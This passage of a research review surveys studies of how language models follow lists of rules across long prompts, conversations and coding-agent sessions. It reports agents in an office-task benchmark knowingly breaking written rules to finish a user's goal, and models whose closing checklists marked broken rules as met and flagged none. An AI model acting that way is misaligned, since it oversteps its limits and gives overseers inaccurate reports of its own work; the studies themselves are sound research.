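| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The tasks with outlines have up to 80 rules, and those without have roughly a tenth as many. All the models in the table except GPT-5 nano, a small model, still did better with the outlines. Goldstein and colleagues also kept the number of rules for a section constant and added rules elsewhere in the document. Each addition lowered the section's score by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, but by only 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. A strong model handles a long list much like several short ones if each rule applies to a particular section.

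The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of scope, because the two kinds of task also use different documents and rules. In addition, the program that generates the tasks doesn't check whether the rules on a task are compatible, which matters more when they all govern the same text. Even in the ice hockey example, the rules conflict somewhat, because the German word for "tournament" is "Turnier".

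Self-check lists contain many rules of the harder kind. In the office manager's list, only the rules about the first and last sentences apply to a fixed place. The word limit, the two prohibitions and the rule about courteous tone apply to the whole email.

### Conditions, procedures and presentation

A model can break a conditional rule, such as "if the recipient is a customer, include the order number", by misjudging whether the condition holds or by failing to act on a correct judgment. AgentIF, the benchmark built from real applications, includes such rules. According to Kutomanov's review, models did worst on AgentIF's instructions when the rules had a complex structure or described how to use tools. When a rule's condition is false, a model satisfies the rule by doing nothing, so pass rates will make conditional rules look easy if a test seldom triggers their conditions.

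Procedural rules govern how a model carries out a task. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents, which are models that operate software to complete tasks, follow these rules. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to her husband's email about dinner, and a standing instruction requires the agent to text him afterwards asking him to check his email. The benchmark simulates 35 services, including email, calendars and payment systems. Judge models read the record of the agent's actions to decide whether it followed the instructions, separately from whether it completed the task.

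Twelve models attempted 196 tasks with such instructions. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent did the task correctly and gave an acceptable final response but broke an instruction. The lists were short, with a median of three instructions per task. However, the task writers started with tasks that a strong model could do and added instructions until it failed, so ordinary instructions would probably cause fewer failures of this kind.

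On average, models most often broke rules about what to say and how to present it, when to ask for missing information, and which procedures to follow, such as not repeating a search. The result for procedures comes from only 16 of the 1,046 checks. Yang and colleagues counted rules about the order of actions separately, and the best model on those, Gemini 3.8 Flash, broke only 1.8%, while the best model on the other procedures, GLM 5.2, broke 10.0%. Rules about asking for information are often conditional because they tell the agent when to ask and when to go ahead. GPT 6 Astra broke only 1.1% of them, so a strong model can follow conditional rules reliably in at least some settings.

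### Does the order of the list matter?

Three results appear to disagree about whether a rule's place in the list matters. In IFScale, the test with up to 500 required words, models made about as many errors in the last third of a short list as in the first third. Kutomanov reports that the gap between late and early errors grew with the list and peaked at 150 to 200 words, where models missed late words noticeably more often. On even longer lists, the errors were spread evenly again.

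Kutomanov also describes an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who rearranged the rules within a prompt and found that models did best when the hardest rules came first. Vasileva puts the effect of order in that study at up to 25%. But in a separate experiment, Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt and found that order had almost no effect. The correlation between a rule's position and its pass rate averaged 0.029 in absolute value, and was positive at some list lengths and negative at others.

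These findings conflict less than they seem to. Vasileva's lists had at most twelve rules, and IFScale also found little imbalance on short lists. Shuffling also tests something different from what Zeng tested. It shows that the third place on a list is no better on average than the ninth, but putting hard rules before easy ones could still help, because random orders rarely have that pattern.

Differences between models could hide an effect as well. In another experiment in Kutomanov's review, Li and colleagues asked models to include between 3 and 20 given words. GPT-4 and two other models favoured words early in the list, while two Llama models favoured late ones. Vasileva reports the correlations by list length but not by model, and pooling models with opposite preferences would cancel much of the effect. So there is no good evidence for a single best position on a short list, and a developer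 would have to test the order on the model in use.

### Competition with the task

The task itself can also make a model break rules. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added further work, such as trivia questions, arithmetic problems or an article to summarise, to 90 prompts from IFEval. With only the original request, the three models tested (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B) followed the formatting rule in 86% to 89% of answers. With five arithmetic problems added, they followed it in 67% to 72%.

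Compliance fell most for rules about the end of the answer. Adding a single arithmetic problem lowered DeepSeek's success at ending with a required phrase by 50 percentage points, and the other two models' by 17. Compliance with bans on commas and on particular words hardly fell, except that DeepSeek lost 11 points on commas. Each figure comes from six prompts run three times, so one answer changes it by almost 6 points. Mittal explains the pattern by comparing it to human memory for intentions. A model can apply a ban at every word, but a closing phrase has to be recalled at the right moment, after much unrelated text.

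Some of what looks like forgetting may instead be uncertainty about the rule's scope. The prompts give the original request with its rule, then add "Additionally, please also complete the following" and the extra problem. A model could reasonably write the requested letter, end it with the required phrase and then solve the problem. The code would fail that answer because the phrase is no longer at the end of the whole reply.

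Rules can also make the model worse at the task. Mittal reports that o4-mini's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 93% on one problem without a formatting rule to 27% on three problems with the rule. On a single problem, the rule lowered accuracy only to 86%. Accuracy on five problems was 54%, twice as high as on three, so the number of problems alone can't explain the drop to 27%.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, made a better comparison by retesting each model on tasks it had already solved. They derived five rules from the model's own successful answer, covering its length, keywords, style, method and structure, and gave the model the same task with those rules attached. The model had already solved the task with an answer that satisfied the rules, yet it often failed when the rules were stated. Claude Sonnet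 4.5 still solved 97% of the mathematics problems, 93% of the programming tasks and 85% of the questions that require combining several facts. GLM-Z1-32B, a smaller model, solved only 38% of its programming tasks again.

Part of this loss occurs even without rules. As a control, Qi and colleagues rewrote the mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with rules, but added no rules. Six models then solved 93% to 98% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 87% to 91% with the rules. For five of the six models, the loss from rewriting was roughly half or more of the loss with rules, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. A model that solved a difficult problem once may fail on any new version of it. The automatic scoring also rejected some correct solutions because they lacked a unit or had the wrong format.

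A model can satisfy a long list of rules and still get the task wrong. When eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords in their mathematics answers, they satisfied over 94% of the keyword rules on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the decline in problems solved came with the first five keywords.

### What attention can show

Qi and colleagues measured attention to look for a cause. When a model computes the next token, attention weights determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token. The model has many sets of these weights, called heads. For each head, the researchers found the smallest group of tokens that received half of the weight and calculated what share of that group came from the rules. They divided this by the rules' share of the whole context, so that a long list would not score higher just for being long. They then averaged the results over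 the heads in the model's last four layers.

When seven models worked on mathematics problems, they gave the rules more attention in failed answers than in successful ones, and the difference grew towards the end of the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to rules interferes with reasoning.

The measurement shows that the attention weights were concentrated differently in good and bad answers, but it can't show that the attention caused the failures. A model may attend more to the rules after its solution has gone wrong because there is little else to build on, or difficult problems may produce both the errors and the extra attention. A large weight on a rule also doesn't guarantee a large influence on the next word, and information from the rule can reach the answer through other tokens that already encode it. High attention to a rule also doesn't mean that the model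 compared its text with that rule.

Changing a model's attention and observing the result is a stronger test. Vasileva describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which models performed worse as prompts contained more sub-tasks. In the experiment, directing attention to the relevant sub-tasks recovered 6 to 10 percentage points without retraining. This is evidence that attention affects how models combine instructions, but it doesn't confirm Qi and colleagues' specific explanation.

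### Rules that need judgement

Self-check lists contain many rules such as "cut unnecessary words", "support every claim" and "keep the tone courteous". The counting studies mostly leave these rules out because no short program can test them. For this reason, Vasileva rejected "maintain formal tone throughout", a rule that each paragraph introduce a new argument, and a rule that the answer be factually accurate.

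Results for other rules make it hard to predict how well models would follow a rule like "Cut unnecessary words." It applies to every sentence, like the rules for which compliance falls fastest in Vasileva's experiment. But it doesn't require an exact count, and developers already train models to write clearly, so models may often satisfy it by default.

Benchmarks with judge models give some evidence. In the tests by Goldstein and colleagues, the strongest models satisfied nearly all the rules about what a section should discuss, but had more trouble with rules about tables, lists, code and capital letters. Adding rules checked by a judge model lowered GPT-5 nano's score more than adding rules checked by code. Vasileva reports a similar ranking from InFoBench, an earlier benchmark that splits instructions into yes-or-no questions. Models did best on content and style, and worst on numbers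 and linguistic rules.

These results suggest that many judged rules are easier for strong models than exact counts. They could also mean that judge models are lenient, as one was in *When Instructions Multiply*. The judge used by Goldstein and colleagues agreed only moderately with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect). Qi and colleagues found that rules about style, method and structure harmed the task less than rules about length and keywords, but that result doesn't show how often the models followed the first group.

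Human raters are an imperfect standard too, and few of these studies report how often raters agree. Yang and colleagues had reviewers examine 400 verdicts by judge models, and the reviewers overturned 12. But they saw each verdict and its explanation first, which may have influenced them, and the study doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with each other. The most useful figure is the 85% agreement between experts that Kutomanov cites for one benchmark. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two raters each passed 80% of answers at random, they would agree 68% of the time.

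Disagreements also add up over a list. If two experts agree on each rule's verdict 85% of the time, independently of the other rules, they will agree on all twenty verdicts in a twenty-rule list for only about 4% of answers. When rules take judgment to check, the share of answers that pass all of them therefore depends heavily on who judges.

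## What happens when the rules sit in a long prompt or conversation?

In most of the experiments described so far, a model received one short prompt and wrote one answer. But self-check lists are often used in long prompts or conversations. The office manager might put the six email rules in a system prompt above a fifty-page staff handbook, or state them once and expect the model to still follow them forty messages later.

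The text around the rules, the conversation (counted in *turns*, each a user message and its reply), the answer, and the list of rules can all be long, and they usually grow together. Each turn adds text to the context, users add rules as the conversation goes on, and the early part of a long answer becomes context for the later part. If compliance is lower at the end of a conversation, any of the four may be the cause.

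### Finding a fact in a long text

Much of the research on long contexts tests whether a model can find a fact. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last. According to Kutomanov's review, GPT-3.5 answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory, with no documents, and did worse than that when the document containing the answer was in the middle.

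*RULER* (2024) tested 17 models on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models easily found a single planted sentence, but almost all got worse with length at harder tasks, such as combining several facts. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) made the search harder with questions that share no words with the planted sentence, so the model has to recognise a connection in meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models in Kutomanov's account of the test scored less than half their scores on short texts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

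Models from 2026 do much better. In a separate experiment from the one on rule counts, Eliav generated a reference book about 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, which no model could know from training. Five models received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it and answered questions such as what the star in a particular system is called. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. Beyond that, the results depended on the model and the book's layout. The table shows the share of correct answers in some of the conditions where the layouts differed.

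| Model and length | Markdown | Plain lines | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95% | 85% | 97% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 100% | 93% | 97% | 95% |

No layout was consistently best. Haiku did worst with plain lines, but that version of the book was the shortest, at about 94,000 tokens compared with 128,000 for the table, so the amount of text can't explain Haiku's drop.

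Eliav also asked questions that contained an error, such as whether a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide when the book gave 412 thousand. The models agreed with the error at most 8.3% of the time, but they declined to answer more often as the text grew. Haiku declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens, 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000. At 64,000 tokens it could still answer nearly all the ordinary questions, so the refusals began before its recall failed. Sonnet 5 declined 79% at 512,000 tokens.

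When the book didn't contain the requested fact, no model invented one in any of 5,760 answers. But as Eliav points out, a model that declines every question would also invent nothing, so the result is less reassuring at lengths where refusals are common.

Obeying a rule differs from finding a fact. The question about the star identifies the system to look for, and the model has to find it only once. A ban on commas has to influence every sentence of an email, even though the request for the email doesn't refer to the ban. A model with perfect recall at 64,000 tokens could therefore still break a rule it read that far back.

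Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, measured a similar gap between finding information and using it. They put a problem at the start of a prompt, a long stretch of irrelevant text after it, and the question at the end. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Larger models lost less accuracy. With blank space as the filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any of four tasks. None of these tasks involved a rule about the form of the answer, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to self-check lists.

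### Instruction files for coding agents

Coding agents provide a more direct test. These models read and edit software projects, and developers give them standing rules in a file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most of them with the model Sonnet 4.6. The file included a rule to begin every new or changed function (a self-contained block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agents wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions, so agents that did write it were following the rule.

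McMillan kept the rule at the top and varied the length of the file. With a 25-line file, the agent complied in 60% of functions, compared with 65% at 100 lines, 68% at 250 and 64% at 500. In a 250-line file, compliance was 68% with the rule at the top, 62% at the bottom, and 63% to 64% in between. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and there is no sign of a dip in the middle like the one for facts. The test could have missed an effect of position smaller than about 6 points.

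Making the file longer did not detectably reduce compliance with one simple rule. But even 500 lines is short compared with the longer versions of Eliav's book. The agent also ignored the rule in about a third of functions, whatever the file looked like. Compliance depended much more on the task. It was 84% when the agent built a button and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar.

These files also strongly influenced agents in other tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the instructions well and tested their code more thoroughly as a result, although they did not complete significantly more tasks. In a study by Xu and Wu, described in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), two coding agents followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. But the rules in a file can only affect an agent that reads it. In another study described in *Markdown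 Is Not a Firewall*, agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

### Rules given earlier in a conversation

*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models lose track of rules scattered through a conversation. Users asked questions about images for up to 20 turns and, between questions, added up to six rules for all later answers, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. Code checked the answers, and the per-rule pass rate, averaged over three models, fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Later turns also had more rules in force, so the longer conversation, the added rules or both could have caused the fall.

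In a second, more informative version of the test, Epstein and colleagues left the conversation unchanged and repeated all the rules at the end.

| Model | Rules scattered | Rules also repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |

Epstein and colleagues report an average gain of 22.3 percentage points. Both versions had the same questions and the same number of rules, so the models must have been able to follow many of the rules they had broken. For Claude, repetition removed almost nine tenths of the failures, which suggests that its main difficulty was finding the rules. For Gemini, it removed half, and the remaining failures occurred even with the rules repeated at the end. This division between failures to find rules and failures to follow them is approximate, because repeating the list also signals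 that the rules still apply, which may have been unclear after fifteen turns about something else.

Multi-IF, a benchmark by He and colleagues from the same year, extends IFEval prompts to three turns and adds one rule in each of the second and third turns. In Kutomanov's summary, all 14 models did worse with every turn and increasingly broke rules they had followed earlier. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7%. As in MMMT-IF, the number of rules rose with the number of turns.

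*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by keeping the rules the same for 50 turns in some conversations. A simulated user asked a new question at each turn. The rules, such as "Don't use any pronouns", came from real chats. The researchers tested ten open-weight models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. An answer passed only if a judge model found that it followed every rule then in force. The table shows how far the share of passing answers fell between the first turn and the last.

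| Rules | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | at most 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |

In conversations with only one rule, a growing list can't explain the decline. The 63% in the last row exaggerates the effect of time, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. A fairer comparison uses only the part after the third rule arrived and compares it with conversations that had three rules throughout. The models still did worse when the rules had been added one at a time.

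In other conversations, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. At first, the models followed each new rule about as well as they had followed the original rule at the start, even at turn 41, so a long conversation didn't prevent them from following a rule they had just received. Compliance then fell again, often faster than before.

The judge model is a weak point of this experiment. In a separate test, it rejected 11.5% of answers that satisfied their rule. Kutomanov objects that this error rate is as large as the decline with a single rule, which the paper's summary gives as more than 11%. A constant error rate would lower the scores at every turn and couldn't produce a decline, but Canaverde and colleagues did not test whether the judge makes more errors on later answers.

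Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found that conversation length had no detectable effect on how well models followed rules. They varied the number of rules and the number of turns independently, giving 14 models conversations of four to ten user messages with one to three rules that code can check. Models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the last one. Going from one rule to three, however, cut the share of answers that satisfied every rule from 33.4% to 12.5%.

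SEQUOR's conversations are much longer, but that doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Compliance there already fell within the five or ten turns before each replacement. Two features of ComplexIF's design may have hidden a decline. The tested model wrote only the final answer, after GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier replies. The researchers also discarded every conversation in which the strong model failed to satisfy all the rules in eight attempts. If long conversations cause failures, this step would have removed some of the clearest cases.

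### Rules that must hold through a long answer

Wu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *LongGenbench*, studied the effect of answer length. They asked models for texts of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens made up of many similar parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week of a year. Each prompt had seven rules that assigned a fact to a place in the text, such as a birthday to the entry for June 29, so the number of rules can't explain a difference between short and long answers.

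Kutomanov reports that models broke noticeably more rules after the first 4,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B, a model from 2024, followed 24% of the rules in 16,000-token answers. Some rules failed because the model never reached the place where they applied. In the 32,000-token version, Qwen2-72B wrote only 66% of the required parts. About 45% of the long answers in the study degenerated into repetition.

A later benchmark, *LongWeave* (2025), tested 23 models on answers of up to 8,000 tokens and also found that the strongest ones struggled more as the answers grew longer and the tasks more complex. For newer models, the best evidence comes from the coding sessions with the "// @tracked" rule. The odds that the agent would add the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that added the comment to 80% of first functions would add it to about 63%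 of sixteenth functions.

The actual decline was less regular. Much of it happened within the first three or four functions, and it varied with the task. When the agent added a login system, compliance showed no overall downward trend. When it built a statistics page, compliance in the files that hold the page's reusable parts fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onwards. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data and wants others to replicate it, though it also appeared in a second software project and with another model, Opus 4.6.

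### What the experiments hold fixed

Few of these studies change one kind of length by itself.

| Experiment | What varies | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliav, invented book | Surrounding text | Type of question | Nothing important, but there is no rule to obey |
| McMillan, file length | Surrounding text | The rule and the tasks | Possibly the number of other instructions |
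| Epstein and colleagues, by turn | Turns | Type of question | Number of rules, amount of text |
| Epstein and colleagues, repetition | Where the rules stand | Rules and questions | Emphasis on the rules |
| Canaverde and colleagues, one rule | Turns | The rule | Amount of text, the model's own replies |
| Xu and colleagues | Turns and rules, independently | Authorship of earlier replies | Amount of text |
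| Wu and colleagues | Length of the answer | Number of rules | Number of parts to write |

The effect of the number of turns is the hardest to isolate, because adding turns also adds text. In the word-replacement experiment on GPT-4o mini, Kutomanov estimated separate effects for the length of the text, the position of a word in the answer and the number of rules, and found that increasing any of them lowered the quality of the output. But the model had to copy out the whole text with its replacements, so a longer input always meant a longer answer, which makes the effect of input length hard to isolate too.

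### Why compliance fades

One possible explanation is that a longer context spreads the model's attention over more tokens, so a rule may receive too little to affect the next word. *Found in the Middle* (2024) gives this idea some support, although it tested the use of facts rather than rules. In Vicuna-7B, a small early model, attention depended strongly on a document's position, and the answers tended to draw on the first document. When the researchers corrected the attention weights for position, the model could use relevant documents from the middle.

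But thinner attention can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues ran a version of their test in which two small models could not attend to the filler at all. The models could attend only to the problem and the question, which were 30,000 positions apart, and still lost between 8 and 50 percentage points depending on the task. The distance itself must have caused the loss, which Du and colleagues connect to the positions that are common in training. The replacement results in SEQUOR also count against a simple version of the attention theory, because the models followed a new rule at turn 41 even though it had to compete with forty turns of other text.

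Another explanation is interference from similar text, which can lower scores even when the total amount of text stays the same. Wang and Sun, whose work Kutomanov reviews, gave models a stream of changing values for a set of named items and asked for the latest value of each. With the length of the stream held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two items and scored below 5% with 46. *UNREAL* (2026) found that, on NoLiMa's questions, passages resembling the question lowered the score more than the same number of random passages did.

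Interference could plausibly affect rules too, because a long self-check list contains many similar sentences, and old rules stay in a conversation after the user has replaced them. The one direct test here found no such effect. Compliance with the "// @tracked" rule was 64.1% when McMillan added a second file that told the agent not to put such comments inside functions, compared with 63.7% without the contradiction.

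The model's own earlier replies may also lead it to break a rule. Once a reply contains a forbidden comma, it stays in the context as an example, and the next reply may resemble it. This could explain why the two conversation studies disagree. Models in SEQUOR read their own replies and got worse, while those in ComplexIF read replies by a strong model and did not.

Differences between types of rule support the same conclusion. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) found that several models gradually stopped obeying prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points, but kept including required phrases. In Mittal's tests with single prompts, models obeyed bans well but often failed to include required closing phrases. Copying could explain the reversal. After ten turns, the context contains ten examples of the required phrase,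 but a reply without bullet points offers no equally visible pattern to copy. A single prompt contains no earlier replies.

This evidence is indirect. In SEQUOR, models followed a replacement rule well despite ten earlier replies written under the old one, which suggests a limit to the effect. A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would compare the next answers in two copies of the same conversation, with the earlier replies edited to obey the rule in one copy and break it in the other.

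## Do models break rules they can recite?

If a model breaks a rule late in a conversation but can still repeat the rule correctly, forgetting is a poor explanation for the violation.

### Reciting the brief

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) built a benchmark called DriftBench to test whether models break rules they can recite. It contains 38 research briefs, each with a goal, five to eight binding rules and a few banned moves. One brief is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the peak of measles outbreaks. Its rules include relying on a single existing survey and excluding counties with fewer than 10,000 residents.

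Seven models wrote proposals for these briefs, in 2,116 runs. In some runs the model wrote one answer, and in others it wrote six while the user pressed for improvements with messages such as "Make it more novel and more publishable, but keep it feasible." In control runs, the user sent only the word "Continue" between the first answer and the last. The system prompt told every model to refuse any change that would break a rule and to end each answer with a short self-check list of the rules.

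After each of the first five answers, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to reproduce the rules and banned moves word for word. The original conversation continued without this exchange, so the restatement could not act as a reminder. The last restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. Most of the errors came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose restatements hit an output limit. With a higher limit, it also scored 100%.

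Kruthof counts a run as "knows but violates" if the model restated at least 80% of the items and a judge model found at least one rule broken or stretched in the final proposal. The table gives this rate for the runs under pressure, according to two judges. The last column comes from a separate test in which Claude Opus 4.6 judged each rule individually.

| Model | Knows but violates, Opus 4.6 judging | Knows but violates, GPT-5.4 judging | Share of single rules broken or stretched |
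|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The measles brief set a minimum county size of 10,000 residents. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used 1,000 in its first proposal and kept that figure to the end. It restated the rule correctly after the fifth answer, but its final checklist listed the rule with the wrong number and marked it as met.

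The same run shows a weakness in the recall test. After the second and fourth answers, the model also restated the rule with 1,000, perhaps because it was copying from its own proposals. It got the other eight of nine items right (89%), so it would have passed the 80% threshold while misquoting the rule it was breaking. This rarely affects the published rates, because the final restatements were almost perfect. When a second grader accepted only exact wording, one of 304 restatements fell below the threshold.

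### How serious the departures were

The two judges scored the same proposals, but their departure rates for GPT-5.4 differ by 34 percentage points. Adherence is scored from 0 to 4, and a run counts as a departure if it scores below 4. Opus gave scores about half a point higher on average. Since most runs score 3 or 4, a slightly stricter judge counts many more of them as departures. The judges agree much better on the effect of pressure, which lowered the average score compared with single answers by 0.32 points according to Opus and 0.34 according to GPT-5.4.

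Most of the departures were mild. A score of 3 means the proposal breaks no rule but stretches one or handles it ambiguously. When Opus was the judge, 91% of the knows-but-violates runs received this score, and about two thirds did when GPT-5.4 was the judge.

Many answers also fell short without pressure. In the original scoring, 33% of single answers scored below 4, compared with 31% of "Continue" conversations and 53% of pressured ones. GPT-5.4 judged Claude's proposals in that scoring, and Opus judged the rest. GPT-5.4's own adherence hardly changed under pressure. In a small follow-up with coding tasks, Flash-Lite broke or stretched a rule in 19 of 20 single answers and 16 of 20 pressured conversations, so pressure can't have been the cause there.

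The rule-by-rule verdicts are milder still, and they don't fit the overall verdicts. No brief has more than eight rules, so a proposal that fails one rule fails at least 12.5% of its list. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals failed an average of 6.2% of their rules, so at most half of them can have failed any rule. But Opus marked 75% of them as departures when it scored each proposal as a whole. Opus may be penalising whole proposals for faults that it doesn't attribute to any single rule.

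Human raters give the best evidence that some violations were serious. Kruthof and three volunteers rated 109 of the proposals, with three raters for each, without knowing which model had written them or under what conditions. They found an outright violation in 15 of 41 proposals written under pressure (36.6%), compared with 2 of 26 single answers (7.7%). The samples are small, and the raters differed widely in strictness. One rater marked 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals, and another marked 86 in a set of the same size.

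On 486 rules that human raters also assessed, Opus and GPT-5.4, judging rule by rule, found no outright violations, while the humans found 27. The judges had read the models' closing checklists, which Kruthof removed from the human raters' copies, so a claim of compliance may have influenced the judge models.

### What the closing checklists claimed

Kruthof also compared the models' checklists with the judges' verdicts. In the pressured runs of the five commercial models, including some with extra reminders, the rule-by-rule judges found 282 broken or stretched rules. The models' final checklists included 229 of them. The models marked 223 as met, gave no verdict on the other six, and flagged none as a problem.

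The models didn't flag any of the 4,052 satisfied rules on their checklists either, so the checklists gave readers no help in finding problems. The models acknowledged departing from the rule in only two of the 282 final answers, although the system prompt had told them to speak up when they disagreed with the brief.

It is less certain that the checklists were wrong. When Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 re-examine 50 of the 282 cases using only the final answer, the model agreed that the proposal departed from the rule in 6, disagreed in 19 and could not tell in 25. Many of the unclear cases involved claims that no reader could verify, such as that the study was within budget, with no breakdown of costs. The judges rated only 14 of the 282 cases as outright violations. The checklists covered seven of those and flagged none of them.

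### Rules that agents wrote down first

A model in DriftBench restates the rules because it is asked to, and the question may remind it of the brief. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) observed models that mentioned the rule without being asked. The agents carried out office tasks in seven invented organisations, including a payments company and a university. In each of the 97 scenarios, the agent could complete the user's request only by breaking a rule, and the user was away. To follow the rule, the agent had to leave the task unfinished and report back. Code checked whether it had broken the rule.

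The rule was either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task referred to. In half of these runs, the agent also received instructions to finish the task and a message to keep going whenever it stopped early. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, averaged over twelve models.

| Place of the rule | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to persist |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
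| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When the agents were instructed to persist, they broke a rule from a document in 1,016 runs, and they had seen the text of the rule in 99.1% of them. A judge model read 98 such runs and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. The most common reason they gave for going ahead was the user's goal, which they cited in 83% of the judged violations.

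These agents had restated the rule unprompted while working on the task, so forgetting is an even less plausible explanation than in DriftBench. But the rates don't predict what happens in ordinary work, where a task and its rules are usually compatible. The rates also vary widely between models. When instructed to persist, gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of the document rules and GLM 5.3 broke 1.0%. All twelve models are open-weight, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial ones.

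### Rules that models state for themselves

Models also have rules that come from their training rather than from a prompt. The audit *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, April 2026) asked four models to describe their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request, then tested them on such requests in new conversations that didn't mention those policies. Llama-3.3-70B behaved as it had said it would 25% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 29%, GPT-4.1 55% and o4-mini 80%. The o4-mini score excludes 13 kinds of request for which the model gave no policy clear enough to test.

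The audit shows how well these models describe themselves. It provides little evidence about recall, because the models were not ignoring a rule in front of them. In some cases the mistake was probably in the description, not the behavior. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it would refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, but when asked, it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, which posed little danger. Mittal acknowledges that the questionnaire may have pushed models towards absolute rules by demanding precise and testable criteria.

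A model can also follow a rule that it can't state. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, but never mentioned a rule against them. Afterwards the model left out all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes, up from 4%. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

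This may be partly because the model had learned to avoid the words themselves, and it has to write "garlic" to report that it avoids garlic. After training, it also mentioned the banned ingredients much less often when describing what a professional chef would use. So how well a model recites its rules is only weak evidence of whether it will follow them.

### What a model's activations register

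Researchers can also look for a rule inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from those numbers, such as whether a certain rule applies. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact, but the model might not use it.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used probes to study conflicts between two stated rules. They gave eight open models one rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one from the user, such as replying in JSON (a data format) and replying in plain prose. Every model followed a rule more than 94% of the time when it was the only one given. When the rules conflicted, the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time, so a model may break a rule it usually follows if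 another rule conflicts with it.

Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest figure. Just before the model began its reply, a probe could predict which rule it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and the style of the prompts were 80% accurate. The probe doesn't test whether the model still represents the rule it doesn't follow, so this isn't quite evidence that the model registers a rule and ignores it.

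To test whether the signal influenced the model's behaviour, Balp-Straffon and colleagues changed the activations while the model was writing. On four kinds of conflict, pushing the activations in one direction raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent answers. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 15.6%. So a signal can predict the model's behaviour well but have little influence on it.

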